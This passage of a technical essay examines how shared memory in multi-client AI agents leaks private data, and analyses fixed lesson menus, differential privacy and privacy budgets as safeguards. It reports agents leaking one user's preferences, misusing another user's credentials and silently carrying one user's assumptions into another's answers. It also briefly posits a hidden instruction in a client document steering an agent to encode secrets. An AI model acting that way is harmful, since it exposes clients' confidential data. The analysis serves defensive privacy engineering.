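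Preferences leaked far more often. Each user had rules for documents, such as a file name, a date format and a ban on bulleted lists. In between 0.9% and 4.8% of probes, one user's preference appeared in another user's memory. A preference probably looks more like part of the task than a passport number does. This is worrying for businesses because a trade secret is often a particular way of doing things. For example, A's habit of offering a discount to customers who threaten to leave looks a lot like a useful lesson about customer service.

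In ShareMem, a shared lesson describes a procedure and names the kinds of preference to check, and the agent looks up the values in the current user's own store. The software determines which user's store the agent searches, so the model can't select another. This makes the lookup secure by construction, but a language model still has to remove private values from the lessons, and Hu and colleagues did not test how often that fails.

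They did test a permissive version in which agents could also see other users' preferences, labeled as belonging to someone else and not to be copied. Among failed tasks where the agent had seen such preferences, it wrongly used one about 3.4% of the time on each of two benchmarks. The rate reached 10.7% for one model on the coding benchmark. A label in the prompt therefore doesn't reliably control how a model uses the text, but the audit covered only failed tasks and didn't measure leaks in ShareMem itself.

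*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) also studied labels in the prompt, using a store that mixed the logins of 99 users. Searches returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required, but agents seldom used it. They did so mainly when the user's own login was missing and a single login from another user appeared as if it were theirs. Putting the owner's name in the text cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. This prevents accidents but does little for confidentiality, because the model has still read the other user's password. In the experiment, only a separate store for each user kept other users' passwords out of the prompt.

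### When the secret is part of the task

The facts in form.txt had nothing to do with the programming tasks, so a splitter could discard them without understanding much. That would be harder with a bookkeeping agent, because the secrets are in the records it works on.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Its benchmark has 265 workplace scenarios and labels each fact in them by whether the task needs it and which colleagues may know it. For example, someone scheduling a meeting needs to know that a colleague is busy at ten but not that the colleague has a medical appointment. The scenarios include no attacker, and every task can be completed without revealing anything improper.

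A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, strongly instructed to protect privacy, passed on 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to its task, 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact the task needed, and 42.9% of the facts that seemed relevant but weren't. MIXUA's planted facts resemble the unrelated facts, while A's legal invoices for the purchase of S resemble the attached details.

Gupta and colleagues also gave each agent a private store and a store that everyone shared, and let the model decide what to put in each. In this version each user had their own agent, and the agents messaged each other directly. Their messages and stores together exposed 35.6–50.0% of the facts that some colleague was not allowed to know, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. Without the stores, the range was 14.9–28.0%. These figures aren't directly comparable with MIXUA's 0.02%, because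 Gupta and colleagues count a fact as leaked if it leaks in any of three runs, and their agents share information to finish a joint task, without a dedicated splitter. Even so, the gap is too large to treat MIXUA's rate as typical.

Extra filters help, but they also remove useful information. The best filter Gupta and colleagues tested on the single agent cut improper disclosures from 24.8% to about 6%, but it also reduced the share of necessary facts the agent gathered from 97.0% to 77.9%. Human annotators also found it hard to judge who may know a fact, agreeing with the benchmark's labels in 80.6% of cases.

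### Contamination without an attacker

A lesson can also carry one client's assumptions into another client's work. In an example from *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a hospital database agent correctly tells one user that no patients were admitted last year. A second user explains that by "last year" they mean the past 12 months, and the agent stores this. When a third user asks the original question, the agent applies the second user's definition without saying so and gives the wrong number.

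Yang, Li and colleagues ran later users' tasks with and without an earlier user's harmless request in the shared memory and counted how often the outcome changed. Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference with nearly the same comparison, so the experiment measures interference directly. Across three datasets, the outcome changed in 57–71% of runs. The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers chose pairs of requests that might clash, so ordinary use should produce fewer changes.

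They then had a language model rewrite each record before storage to remove anything that applied only to the user it came from. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on office chat, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital datasets. The hospital agent's memory includes the code it wrote for earlier questions, and a user's rounding rule can remain in that code after the model has cleaned the text. Bookkeeping agents that save scripts and spreadsheet formulas would have the same problem, since a formula can contain client A's discount rate.

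### What planted facts cannot show

Tests with planted facts are useful for finding failures. They are much weaker as evidence that secrets are safe.

Most of the MIXUA probes could detect only exact copies of the planted text, because a language model checked for paraphrases in a random 20% of them. The splitter is meant to reword text, so it could turn "A is acquiring S" into "expect a change of owner at this supplier", which an exact search would miss.

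A search for single facts also misses what several lessons reveal together. One shared lesson might explain how to book the legal costs of a purchase, and another, appearing the same week, might recommend checking S's contracts for change-of-ownership clauses. Neither names A, but if the firm has three clients, B knows that the lessons came from A or C and may know that only A has the money to buy a supplier.

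The 18,000 probes are weaker evidence than they look, because the five users had only 83 private facts between them, according to Wang and colleagues' tables, so the probes tested the same few facts repeatedly. The run with 100 users is better evidence, with no leaks in 268,215 probes, but its private facts were also unrelated to the tasks.

Even if only 0.02% of private facts leak, a firm with 20,000 of them in its files should expect about four leaks, and it won't know which facts leaked. Wang and colleagues warn that low leakage in their probes doesn't justify deploying a shared memory without access control and privacy review. No one in their tests tries to extract secrets from the store, and attackers do considerably better than chance.

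### A fixed menu of lessons

A firm can provably limit leakage by having the agent choose shared lessons from a fixed list instead of writing them. Suppose the firm publishes a list of 64 entries before the agent reads any client's files. Sixty-three are lessons, such as "the portal takes dates with the day before the month", and the last is "no new lesson". Every Friday the agent reads all the clients' records and picks one entry, which it may then use in every client's sessions. The agent may choose for any reason, but it can't add any text of its own.

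To measure what such a choice reveals, Geoffrey Smith proposed in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) to look at an observer's chance of guessing a secret in one try. Let $X$ be the secret, with probability $p(x)$ of having the value $x$, and let $Y$ be what the observer sees. The best chance of guessing correctly before and after seeing $Y$ is

$$V(X) = \max_x p(x), \qquad V(X \mid Y) = \sum_y \max_x \, p(x)\, p(y \mid x).$$

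The min-entropy leakage is the number of times this chance doubles:

$$L = \log_2 \frac{V(X \mid Y)}{V(X)}.$$

The limit follows in one step. Since $p(y \mid x)$ is at most 1, each term in the sum is at most $\max_x p(x)$, which is $V(X)$. There is one term for each possible output, so with $|Y|$ possible outputs

$$V(X \mid Y) \le |Y| \cdot V(X) \quad \text{and therefore} \quad L \le \log_2 |Y|.$$

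With 64 entries, one release reveals at most 6 bits. Suppose the price A will pay for S is one of 1,024 equally likely amounts. B's chance of guessing it is 1/1,024 before the release and at most 1/16 afterwards. A hundred releases have $64^{100}$ possible sequences, so together they reveal at most 600 bits. The proof treats the whole sequence as one output, so the bound holds even if later choices depend on earlier ones.

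The same calculation gives a limit for other kinds of release.

| What the agent may release | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A yes or no | 1 bit |
| One choice from 64 entries | 6 bits |
| 100 choices from 64 entries | 600 bits |
| One free-text lesson of 200 word fragments, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | about 3,300 bits |

A single free-text lesson can therefore carry more than five times as much information as about two years of weekly choices from the menu. The limit needs no assumption about the model, so it holds even if someone hijacks the agent and makes it choose whichever entry best encodes A's secrets. MIXUA's protection has no such guaranteed minimum, because it depends on how well the splitter works.

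The proof depends on the software around the model. The firm must write the menu without using client data, because otherwise the menu leaks. It must also release entries on a fixed schedule, since a lesson that appears an hour after A's session reveals something about A through its timing. Once an entry is released, B's agent can elaborate on it with B's own files and public information without revealing anything more about A.

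The menu also eases the consent problem, in which neither A nor B could read a mixed lesson until both had approved it. Its entries are all public, so each client can read them in advance and refuse any that might reveal something about its own records.

The drawback is that somebody has to think of the lessons beforehand. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent learned a detail of how the programming language Dart handles file errors, and a different user's agent then solved a task it had failed without memory. Few people would have put that detail on a list of 64. But the list can be much longer, because doubling its length adds only one bit to what each release can reveal. A model trained on public text could write a million lessons from the portal's manuals and similar sources, and each choice from that list would reveal at most 20 bits.

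Counting possible outputs doesn't usefully limit leakage through retraining, though. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the limit is 16 billion bits, which is enough to hold a large archive of client files.

### When one bit is the whole secret

A limit in bits on what leaves a client is the right protection for long secrets. If an attacker has to guess a random 128-bit key, 6 leaked bits raise the chance of success only from $2^{-128}$ to at most $2^{-122}$. However, 600 bits can hold 75 characters of ordinary text, which is enough to state that A is buying S, at what price and when.

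Some secrets are much shorter, and one bit is enough to reveal whether A is buying S. Suppose the menu contains "avoid long contracts with suppliers that may change hands", and the agent picks it only if A is buying S. If B thought the purchase was as likely as not, its chance of guessing correctly rises from one half to certainty. The leakage is exactly one bit, which is well within the limit of six but reveals the whole secret.

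Min-entropy leakage can also look tiny when the damage is complete. Suppose B had thought there was only a 1% chance of the purchase. It could already guess "no" and be right 99% of the time, so its chance of being right rises only from 0.99 to 1. The leakage is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.0145 \text{ bits},$$

even though B now always knows whether A is buying S. The measure averages over everything that might have been true, and an unlikely secret counts for little in the average. But an unexpected purchase is the very case that A most wants to hide.

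A smaller menu doesn't solve this, because two entries are enough to reveal the purchase. The firm would have to limit how much A's records can change the probability of each choice, as differential privacy does.

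## Differential privacy with the whole client as the unit

A fixed menu limits how much information can leave client A's records in total, but a single entry can still reveal that A is buying supplier S. Differential privacy instead limits how much one client's data can change the probability of anything the other clients might see. The unit here is everything that one client has ever contributed.

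Let $D$ be the data of all the firm's clients, and write $D \sim D'$ if one of these datasets equals the other plus everything that one client contributed. A system $f$ with random outputs satisfies client-level $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[f(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

Either dataset can stand on the left, so the inequality limits increases and decreases alike.

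The δ allows for exceptions, which can include serious leaks. Suppose a firm has 2,000 clients, and its agent picks one at random and publishes that client's whole file. Adding or removing A changes the probability of any output by at most 1 in 2,000, so the agent satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/2,000, even though it exposes a client's file on every run. A sensible δ is therefore far below one divided by the number of clients. Wutschitz and colleagues give $1/(n \log n)$ as the usual choice for $n$ users. With 2,000 clients and natural logarithms, that δ would still permit an agent to publish a client's whole file in 13% of runs, so a cautious firm would choose a much smaller one.

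### What another client can conclude

Suppose that A's records enter the data only if A is buying S, and that B considers the purchase 10% likely before it sees an output $y$. By Bayes' rule, B's odds afterwards are

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{purchase} \mid y]}{\Pr[\text{no purchase} \mid y]} = \frac{\Pr[y \mid \text{purchase}]}{\Pr[y \mid \text{no purchase}]} \cdot \frac{\Pr[\text{purchase}]}{\Pr[\text{no purchase}]}.$$

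If δ is zero and nobody else's data depends on the purchase, the first fraction on the right is at most $e^\varepsilon$. At ε = 1, odds of 1 to 9 can therefore rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of about 23%. The probability can also fall, but not below about 4%. These limits hold whatever else B knows and however much computing power it has.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | A 1% suspicion rises to at most | A 10% suspicion rises to at most | A 50% suspicion rises to at most |
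|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6% | 15.5% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 23.2% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 16.9% | 69.1% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.96% | 99.995% |

Min-entropy leakage gave almost no weight to a purchase that B thought 1% likely. Differential privacy protects that purchase as well as any other secret, because its limit on the factor by which B's odds can change does not depend on how likely the secret was.

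Wutschitz and colleagues say that only values of ε up to about 1 give meaningful protection in theory, although values up to 10 have weakened concrete attacks in practice. As the last row shows, the theorem at ε = 10 allows B to go from a faint suspicion to near certainty, so any claim of protection at that level has to rest on evidence about attacks.

If A contributes records whether or not it is buying S, the two possibilities differ in what A's records contain. Getting from one to the other takes two steps, removing one version of the records and adding the other. The odds can therefore grow by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$, so at ε = 0.5 a 10% suspicion can rise to 23%.

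### Noninterference as the zero point

When ε = δ = 0, the inequality becomes an equality because it holds in both directions. If two datasets agree on all of B's data, we can turn one into the other by removing A's old files, adding A's new ones, and then doing the same for C. Each step changes only one client's data, so it doesn't change the distribution of B's answers. That distribution is therefore the same under both datasets, which is noninterference.

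Wutschitz and colleagues state this equivalence for the case where each client can read all the data it contributed. If B could not read some of its own contributions, noninterference would also have to stop them from affecting B's answers. If A gives B access to a contract, noninterference lets the contract affect B's answers, but differential privacy still counts it as A's data and limits its effect.

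Tschantz, Kaynar and Datta (2018), in *Formal Verification of Differential Privacy for Interactive Systems*, extend differential privacy to systems that take in data and answer questions over time. Their property, "differential noninterference", requires that two histories differing by one data point give nearly the same probabilities to everything an outsider could observe. If the histories differ by $n$ data points, the probabilities may differ by a factor of up to $e^{n\varepsilon}$.

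The guarantee limits the combined influence of many clients' data less tightly than the influence of one client's data, and this makes learning possible. Under noninterference, other clients' private data could not improve client B's results at all. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent gives B good advice. At ε = 0.5, if $q$ is 10% without client A's data, adding A's data can raise it to at most 16.5%. For the data of 40 clients together, the bound is a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is no practical limit. So the agent can learn what many clients' records agree on, but very little that only A's records show.

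### A client's own answers

The ordinary definition of differential privacy covers every output, including what the agent tells client A about A's own accounts. It therefore limits how much those answers can depend on A's data, which is absurd for an agent that works for A.

Suppose the agent has to choose between two accounting methods for each client, and the right choice depends on that client's file. Let $e_1$ be its error rate for clients who need the first method and $e_2$ its error rate for the others. If swapping one kind of file for the other may change the probability of each choice by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, then

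$$1 - e_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} e_2 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - e_2 \le e^{\varepsilon} e_1.$$

Adding the two lines gives

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{1}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

At ε = 0.5, the agent picks the wrong method at least 38% of the time if the two kinds of client are equally common. More experience doesn't lower this error rate, because the limit applies to how the agent uses the current client's file.

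Shariff and Sheffet (2018), in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, prove a result of this kind for a standard model of learning by trial and error. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a shopper's past purchases, chooses an action, such as a product to suggest, and earns a reward if the choice works. If the learner is differentially private with ε below about 0.69 and δ below 0.25, its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so it does not get better at the task.

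Their remedy is joint differential privacy, which Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Jointly Private Convex Programming*, illustrate with an electricity company. On a hot day the company wants to switch off customers' air conditioners in turn, while making sure that each one still runs for part of every hour when someone is home. Each customer's schedule has to depend on that customer's own habits, but no group of neighbours should be able to work out from their schedules when somebody else is away. Let $M(D)_{-A}$ be everything the system gives to all clients other than A. The definition requires, for every client A and every $D'$ that differs from $D$ only in A's data,

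$$\Pr[M(D)_{-A} \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')_{-A} \in E] + \delta.$$

Client A's own answers may depend on A's data without limit. The protection still holds if clients B and C pool everything they receive, because the inequality covers their outputs jointly.

Under this version, Shariff and Sheffet's learner keeps noisy running totals of what happened with earlier users and combines them with the current user's context. Its total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Privacy can still add a lot of loss. In a simulation with 25 possible actions and ε = 1, the private learners' losses levelled off within about 20 million rounds, while the ordinary learner's total loss was too small to see on the same graph.

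Their unit of privacy is also a single interaction. That suits a shop whose visitors come once, but for a bookkeeping client with a thousand transactions, the guarantee covering the whole client would weaken to a factor of $e^{1000\varepsilon}$.

Joint differential privacy assumes that clients trust whoever runs the learner. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) contrasts it with local differential privacy, in which users add noise to their data before sending it, and the learner's quality suffers much more. A bookkeeping firm already holds all its clients' ledgers, so local differential privacy would benefit them little.

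### One public summary

A simple design gives joint differential privacy with little extra work. The firm computes one summary of all clients' data with an ordinary differentially private method and publishes it to every client, as if on a billboard. Each client's agent then combines the summary with that client's own files. Hsu and colleagues cite this result as the billboard lemma, and its proof takes a few lines.

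Let $M$ be the method that produces the summary, and let $f_B(D_B, y)$ be what B receives when B's data is $D_B$ and the summary is $y$. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in A's data, so that $D_B$ and $D_C$ are the same in both. For any set $E$ of joint outputs to B and C, collect the summaries that lead to it:

$$T = \{\,y : (f_B(D_B, y),\, f_C(D_C, y)) \in E\,\}.$$

This set is the same for $D$ and $D'$, since A's data plays no part in it. B and C receive something in $E$ exactly when the summary falls in $T$, so

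$$\Pr[M(D)_{-A} \in E] = \Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')_{-A} \in E] + \delta.$$

If the agents also make random choices that are independent of the noise in the summary, the same steps work for each possible outcome of those choices. Averaging over the outcomes gives the result.

The lemma assumes nothing about $f_B$, which can be a language model that plans, uses tools and writes thousands of pages. Even if B asks it the same question every day, B learns nothing about A beyond what the summary reveals. But the summary has to be the only path from A's data to B's sessions. The lemma doesn't apply if the provider has retrained the model on A's work without privacy protection, or if A and B share a cache.

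The same idea works for trained models. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (Bietti, Wei and colleagues, 2022) splits a model into a shared part and a part that belongs to one user. Each user's device updates and keeps the user's own part. It sends the server only a proposed change to the shared part, after scaling down any change that exceeds a fixed size. The server then averages the changes and adds noise. The guarantee covers everything a user contributes.

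The error that privacy adds to the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of users and does not depend on how much data each user has. It also shrinks when more of the learning happens in the personal parts, which need no noise. The analysis covers simple models whose training loss has no misleading local minima, so it gives no numbers for a large language model. The structure is close to Digits' layer-cake design, though, and adding noise to the shared layers of such a product would make it an instance of the billboard model.

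### A vote on shared lessons

Suppose the bookkeeping firm has 2,000 clients and keeps its public menu of 63 lessons. The agent reads each client's records in a separate session and casts at most one vote per client, for the lesson that would have helped that client most. The firm's software counts the votes for each lesson, including lessons with no votes, and adds random noise to each count. Every lesson with a noisy count of 10 or more goes on a list that all clients' agents can use.

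The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 2, which gives a value $z$ the density

$$p(z) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,e^{-|z|/2}.$$

The noise values centre on zero and have an average absolute value of 2. If A adds a vote, one count goes up by 1 and the others stay the same. To produce the same score, the noise on that count must be 1 lower, and a shift of 1 changes $p(z)$ by at most a factor of $e^{1/2}$. The scores therefore satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, and so does the list, which depends only on the scores. By the billboard lemma, the whole service satisfies joint differential privacy.

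A lesson with $k$ votes reaches the list with probability $\frac{1}{2}e^{-(10-k)/2}$ if $k \le 10$, and $1 - \frac{1}{2}e^{-(k-10)/2}$ if $k > 10$.

| Clients whose agent voted for the lesson | Chance that the firm shares it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34% |
| 1 | 0.56% |
| 5 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 15 | 96% |
| 20 | 99.7% |
| 40 | 99.99998% |

If the tax portal has rejected the dates of 40 clients, the date-format lesson is almost certain to appear. The lesson "avoid long contracts with suppliers that may change hands", if only A's records support it, appears with probability 0.56%, compared with 0.34% if A abstains. The ratio is $e^{0.5}$, the most the definition allows. If B sees the lesson on the list, a 10% suspicion about A rises to 15.5%. Usually the lesson doesn't appear, and B's suspicion hardly changes.

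The guarantee holds no matter how badly the agent chooses. A hidden instruction in one of A's documents can change A's vote, perhaps to the entry that best signals the purchase, but A still has one vote and the noise covers it. The firm has to trust only the software that separates the sessions, limits each client to one vote and adds the noise. It does not have to trust the language model. In MIXUA, by contrast, what stays private depends on the splitter's judgment.

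The method reduces the benefit of shared learning most when knowledge is rare. The Dart lesson that helped a second user in Wang and colleagues' experiment would stay with the first user until about ten others had discovered it for themselves.

A small firm can learn almost nothing under this guarantee, because three clients' votes can make a lesson at most $e^{1.5}$ (about 4.5) times as likely to appear as no votes. If the firm accepts a 5% chance that a lesson with no support appears, a lesson that all three clients support has at most a 22% chance of appearing. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no other design with the same ε can avoid it.

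With a menu of a million lessons, about 3,400 with no votes would reach the list because of the noise. They would reveal nothing about any client, but they would make the useful ones hard to find. Raising the threshold to 27 brings the expected number of these lessons below one, but a lesson then needs 27 votes for an even chance of being listed. Letting each client vote for ten lessons would require ten times as much noise for the same ε.

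### Lifting the label

Under Denning's rule, the list of lessons has the label ∅, because it depends on the records of clients who may not read each other's data. Adding noise doesn't change the label, since the join depends only on the labels of the inputs. The firm therefore has to declassify the list, and it can cite the differential privacy bound as a numerical justification.

Airavat, a 2010 system for large data-processing jobs in the cloud, already worked on this principle. Tschantz and colleagues describe it as keeping data under mandatory access control, where the system enforces labels that users can't override, and using differential privacy as the basis for declassifying results. In the bookkeeping firm, the software would keep every vote under its client's label and give the label {A, B, C} only to the noisy list. Wutschitz and colleagues likewise treat training with differential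 privacy as a declassification that can make the model's weights public once the operator has chosen an acceptable ε.

This approach also makes consent easier to handle. When one client in 2,000 refuses to let others see a model trained on its data, the firm ordinarily has to retrain the model or withhold it from everybody. In the vote, a client that objects abstains. The result barely changes, because the definition compares the list with and without a given client, so the other 1,999 don't need its permission.

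The calculation of ε is easy to get wrong in a longer program, and type systems can do it automatically. Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce published the first of these in 2010, and its language became known as Fuzz. Every function in Fuzz has a type that includes its sensitivity, the most its result can move when one unit of the input changes by one. The vote count and the noise would have these types:

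$$\text{count} : \;!_{1}\,\text{Clients} \multimap \mathbb{R}, \qquad \text{noise} : \;!_{0.5}\,\mathbb{R} \multimap \bigcirc\mathbb{R}.$$

The subscript is the sensitivity, and the circle marks a random result. When the program feeds one function into the other, the checker multiplies the subscripts and finds that the noisy count has the type

$$!_{0.5}\,\text{Clients} \multimap \bigcirc\mathbb{R},$$

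which means that it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.5. If a programmer accidentally counted every vote twice, the sensitivity of the count would be 2, and the checker would report ε = 1 before the program ever ran. The step in which a language model reads one client's records and picks a lesson doesn't affect the result, because any function that handles clients one by one changes at most one vote when one client changes.

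In Fuzz these numbers are constants. DFuzz, from 2013, lets them depend on values in the program, such as the number of times a loop runs, so the checker can give the total privacy loss as a formula.

A system can leak more than expected even when each function it runs is correct. Tschantz and colleagues checked a program that stores incoming data in arrays of limited size and deletes each array after it has served $t$ queries. Each query satisfied differential privacy with a given ε, which would suggest $t\varepsilon$ in total. The program achieved only the weaker guarantee of $2t\varepsilon$, because one record could affect the answers directly and also push out a later record by filling an array. They considered replacing the separate limits with a single limit on total memory, but then no ε would hold, because one record could influence which records the program dropped for as long as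 it ran.

An agent's shared memory can have the same flaw. If several clients' notes share a store of limited size, client A's notes affect how many of the other clients' notes are kept.

### ε and bits

Differential privacy also implies a limit in bits, which makes it comparable with the menu. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, prove that if δ = 0, the min-entropy leakage about one individual is at most

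$$\log_2 e^{\varepsilon} \approx 1.44\,\varepsilon \text{ bits},$$

even if the observer knows everybody else's data and whatever it believed beforehand. They compare any two values of a person's data, so the lesson vote counts as ε = 1 in their terms, because changing a vote moves two counts. One list therefore reveals at most 1.44 bits about A.

A tighter limit appears in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, by Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011). For a secret with $v$ equally likely values, the leakage is at most

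$$\log_2 \frac{v\,e^{\varepsilon}}{v - 1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

If the price A will pay for S is one of 1,024 amounts, B's chance of guessing it rises from 1 in 1,024 to at most 1 in 377. Without noise, one choice from the 64-entry menu could raise it to 1 in 16. For a yes-or-no secret, the limit is 0.55 bits, which means B could guess right at most 73% of the time instead of half the time.

These limits are small for each client but add up across the group. At ε = 1, a system can reveal a total of up to about 1,100 bits about the yes-or-no secrets of 2,000 clients, and any useful lessons must fit within that limit.

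The converse does not hold. Alvim and colleagues point out that a system can leak arbitrarily few bits and still fail differential privacy for every ε. One very rare output that can occur with one client's data but never with another's is enough. It adds little to the average leakage, but a client who receives it learns the secret for certain.

### Secrets that spread over several clients

The strongest objections concern the choice of the client as the unit. Suppose A's law firm, A's bank and the supplier S are also clients of the bookkeeping firm, and the purchase shows up in all four clients' files. Their four votes for the lesson about long contracts give it a 2.5% chance of appearing, more than seven times the chance without them. If it appears, B's suspicion can rise from 10% to 45%, even though the firm's promise of ε = 0.5 per client still holds.

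Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that differential privacy depends on a hidden assumption that people's records are independent. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, reply with an example inspired by earlier work. Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's condition affects Byron's, so the survey's result can reflect it twice, and changing her condition could have an effect of up to 2ε. Changing only the answer Ada submits has an effect of at most ε, however closely the two are related. On their reading, differential privacy limits the effects of a person's data but not what others can infer from correlations, so it doesn't require independence.

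The reply is right about the theorem. If S's files and the bank's files already point to a sale, A can't hide the purchase by keeping its own records out. Differential privacy guarantees only that A's decision to take part makes little further difference. That guarantee can help a business decide whether to join, but it may disappoint one that wants its purchase to stay secret.

The firm can help by enlarging the unit. If a parent company and its subsidiaries share one vote, ε = 0.5 covers the whole group. This works for connections the firm knows about, but Wutschitz and colleagues warn that when people collaborate, there may be large groups that the organisation handling the data can't identify. A confidential purchase is one example.

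The guarantee for a group of $k$ clients weakens to $k\varepsilon$, on the intuition that a fact many people know is less sensitive. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, reject this intuition. Revealing a secret can still do harm, however many insiders know it. For example, more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a huge leak of offshore financial records, for over a year before they published, and the subject remained secret.

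The vote would fail to protect a secret that many clients hold. Suppose S tells 40 customers in confidence that it will raise its prices in January, and the menu has an entry for suppliers that plan to raise prices. Forty agents vote for it, and the lesson reaches clients whom S never told. The counting software treats this secret the same as the date format. The noise protects each of the 40 customers but not S, which may not even be a client. Protection for S has to come from the menu. The firm can leave out any entry that would be sensitive if it were true, and the clients can check the menu before anyone votes.

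Brown and colleagues also point out that a person's secrets often sit in text that somebody else wrote. In emails from the energy company Enron, an employee gave a colleague his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. Removing everything the wife wrote would leave the number in place. Likewise, removing everything A contributed would leave B's email mentioning a rumour about A.

One could define A's data as every file that concerns A, whoever owns it. The firm would then have to find those files, including any that refer to A only as "the buyer", and a single document could count as a dozen clients' data. Brown and colleagues describe the ideal as "secret-level" privacy, in which adding or removing any one secret makes little difference. They note that it would require knowing where each secret begins and ends, the judgment that differential privacy was meant to avoid.

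They prefer to train language models only on text that people meant for the public and then adapt a copy to each user's private data for that user alone. In a bookkeeping firm, this is the separate-model design, which satisfies noninterference but gives up learning across clients. The vote falls in between. It works well for facts about tax portals and software, which many clients encounter independently and nobody minds sharing, but poorly for facts about other companies, because several clients are likely to hold those in confidence.

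## Privacy budgets for an agent that keeps learning

In the vote on shared lessons, each list released adds a privacy loss of ε = 0.5 for each client. But tax portals change all year, so the bookkeeping firm will want a new list every Friday, and client B can keep all 52 lists and compare them. Client A's protection therefore depends on the total privacy loss, which has to stay within the firm's privacy budget, the limit on ε and δ for all releases combined.

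### Fifty-two lists a year

Suppose each list counts only that week's votes, and A votes every week. Whatever the earlier lists contained, removing A changes the probability of the next one by at most a factor of $e^{0.5}$. Over a year these factors multiply, so the values of ε add up:

$$\left(e^{0.5}\right)^{52} = e^{26}.$$

That allows B's odds to grow by a factor of 196 billion, so the guarantee gives A practically no protection. If the firm lowers ε to 0.05 per list, the total is 2.6, and a 10% suspicion about A can rise to at most 60%.

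Simple addition assumes that all 52 lists point as strongly as they can towards the same conclusion about A, which is very unlikely. Take the logarithm of the factor for one list and call it the privacy loss. Because of the noise, this loss is random. It lies between −ε and ε, and its average is at most $\varepsilon(e^\varepsilon - 1)$, or about $\varepsilon^2$ when ε is small. After $k$ lists, the sum has drifted by about $k\varepsilon^2$, with random swings of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$ on top. A standard bound on such swings shows that, except with probability δ, the total is at most

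$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1).$$

Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published this rule, now called advanced composition, in 2010. The table applies both rules to 52 lists with δ = 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the number of votes a lesson needs for a 50% chance of appearing, if a lesson with no votes has a 0.34% chance.

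| ε per list | Total by simple addition | Total by advanced composition | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 35.8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 500 |

Both totals are valid, so the firm can quote the smaller one. Advanced composition helps only when each list's ε is small. At ε = 0.5, the drift alone comes to 16.9, and the formula gives a larger total than addition. A later refinement gives about 25, which is just as useless. With 52 lists, the two rules give the same total at about ε = 0.24. With fewer than 28 lists, advanced composition never gives a smaller total than addition at this δ.

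A small ε also means more noise. At ε = 0.05, the date-format lesson, with its 40 votes, has a 2.5% chance of appearing in a given week, whereas at 0.5 it was almost certain to appear. Publishing less often requires much less noise for the same total ε. Four quarterly lists at ε = 0.65 also add up to 2.6, and a lesson then needs only about eight votes.

### Running totals

The weekly vote wastes information because the firm ignores all earlier votes. Instead, each agent could vote once for each lesson, in the week it discovers the lesson, and the firm could publish a running total.

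There are two obvious ways to add noise to a running total. The firm can add fresh noise to every total, but then a vote from the first week enters every later total and loses some privacy each time. Or it can add noise once to each week's count and sum the noisy counts. Each vote then enters only one noisy count, but the total after $t$ weeks includes the noise from all $t$ counts.

Dwork and colleagues, in 2010, and Hubert Chan, Elaine Shi and Dawn Song, in 2011, published a compromise called the tree method. The firm counts votes for single weeks and for blocks of 2, 4, 8 and more consecutive weeks, and adds noise once to each count. Any total is then the sum of a few blocks. The first 13 weeks, for example, consist of a block of eight, a block of four and a single week. With 1,024 releases, no total needs more than ten blocks. There are 11 block sizes, from 1 to 1,024, and each week belongs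 to exactly one block of each size. One vote therefore affects at most 11 counts, so the firm can allot ε/11 to each.

The next table shows the largest standard deviation of the noise, in votes, if one vote costs ε = 0.5 overall.

| Method | After 1,024 releases | After about a million releases |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every total | 2,896 | 3 million |
| Noise on each count, then addition | 91 | 2,896 |
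| Tree method | 98 | 266 |

At 1,024 releases, which would take 20 years at one every Friday, the tree is no better than adding up noisy counts. It does better over longer histories, such as that of a service that releases something every 30 seconds for a year.

### One vote or one client

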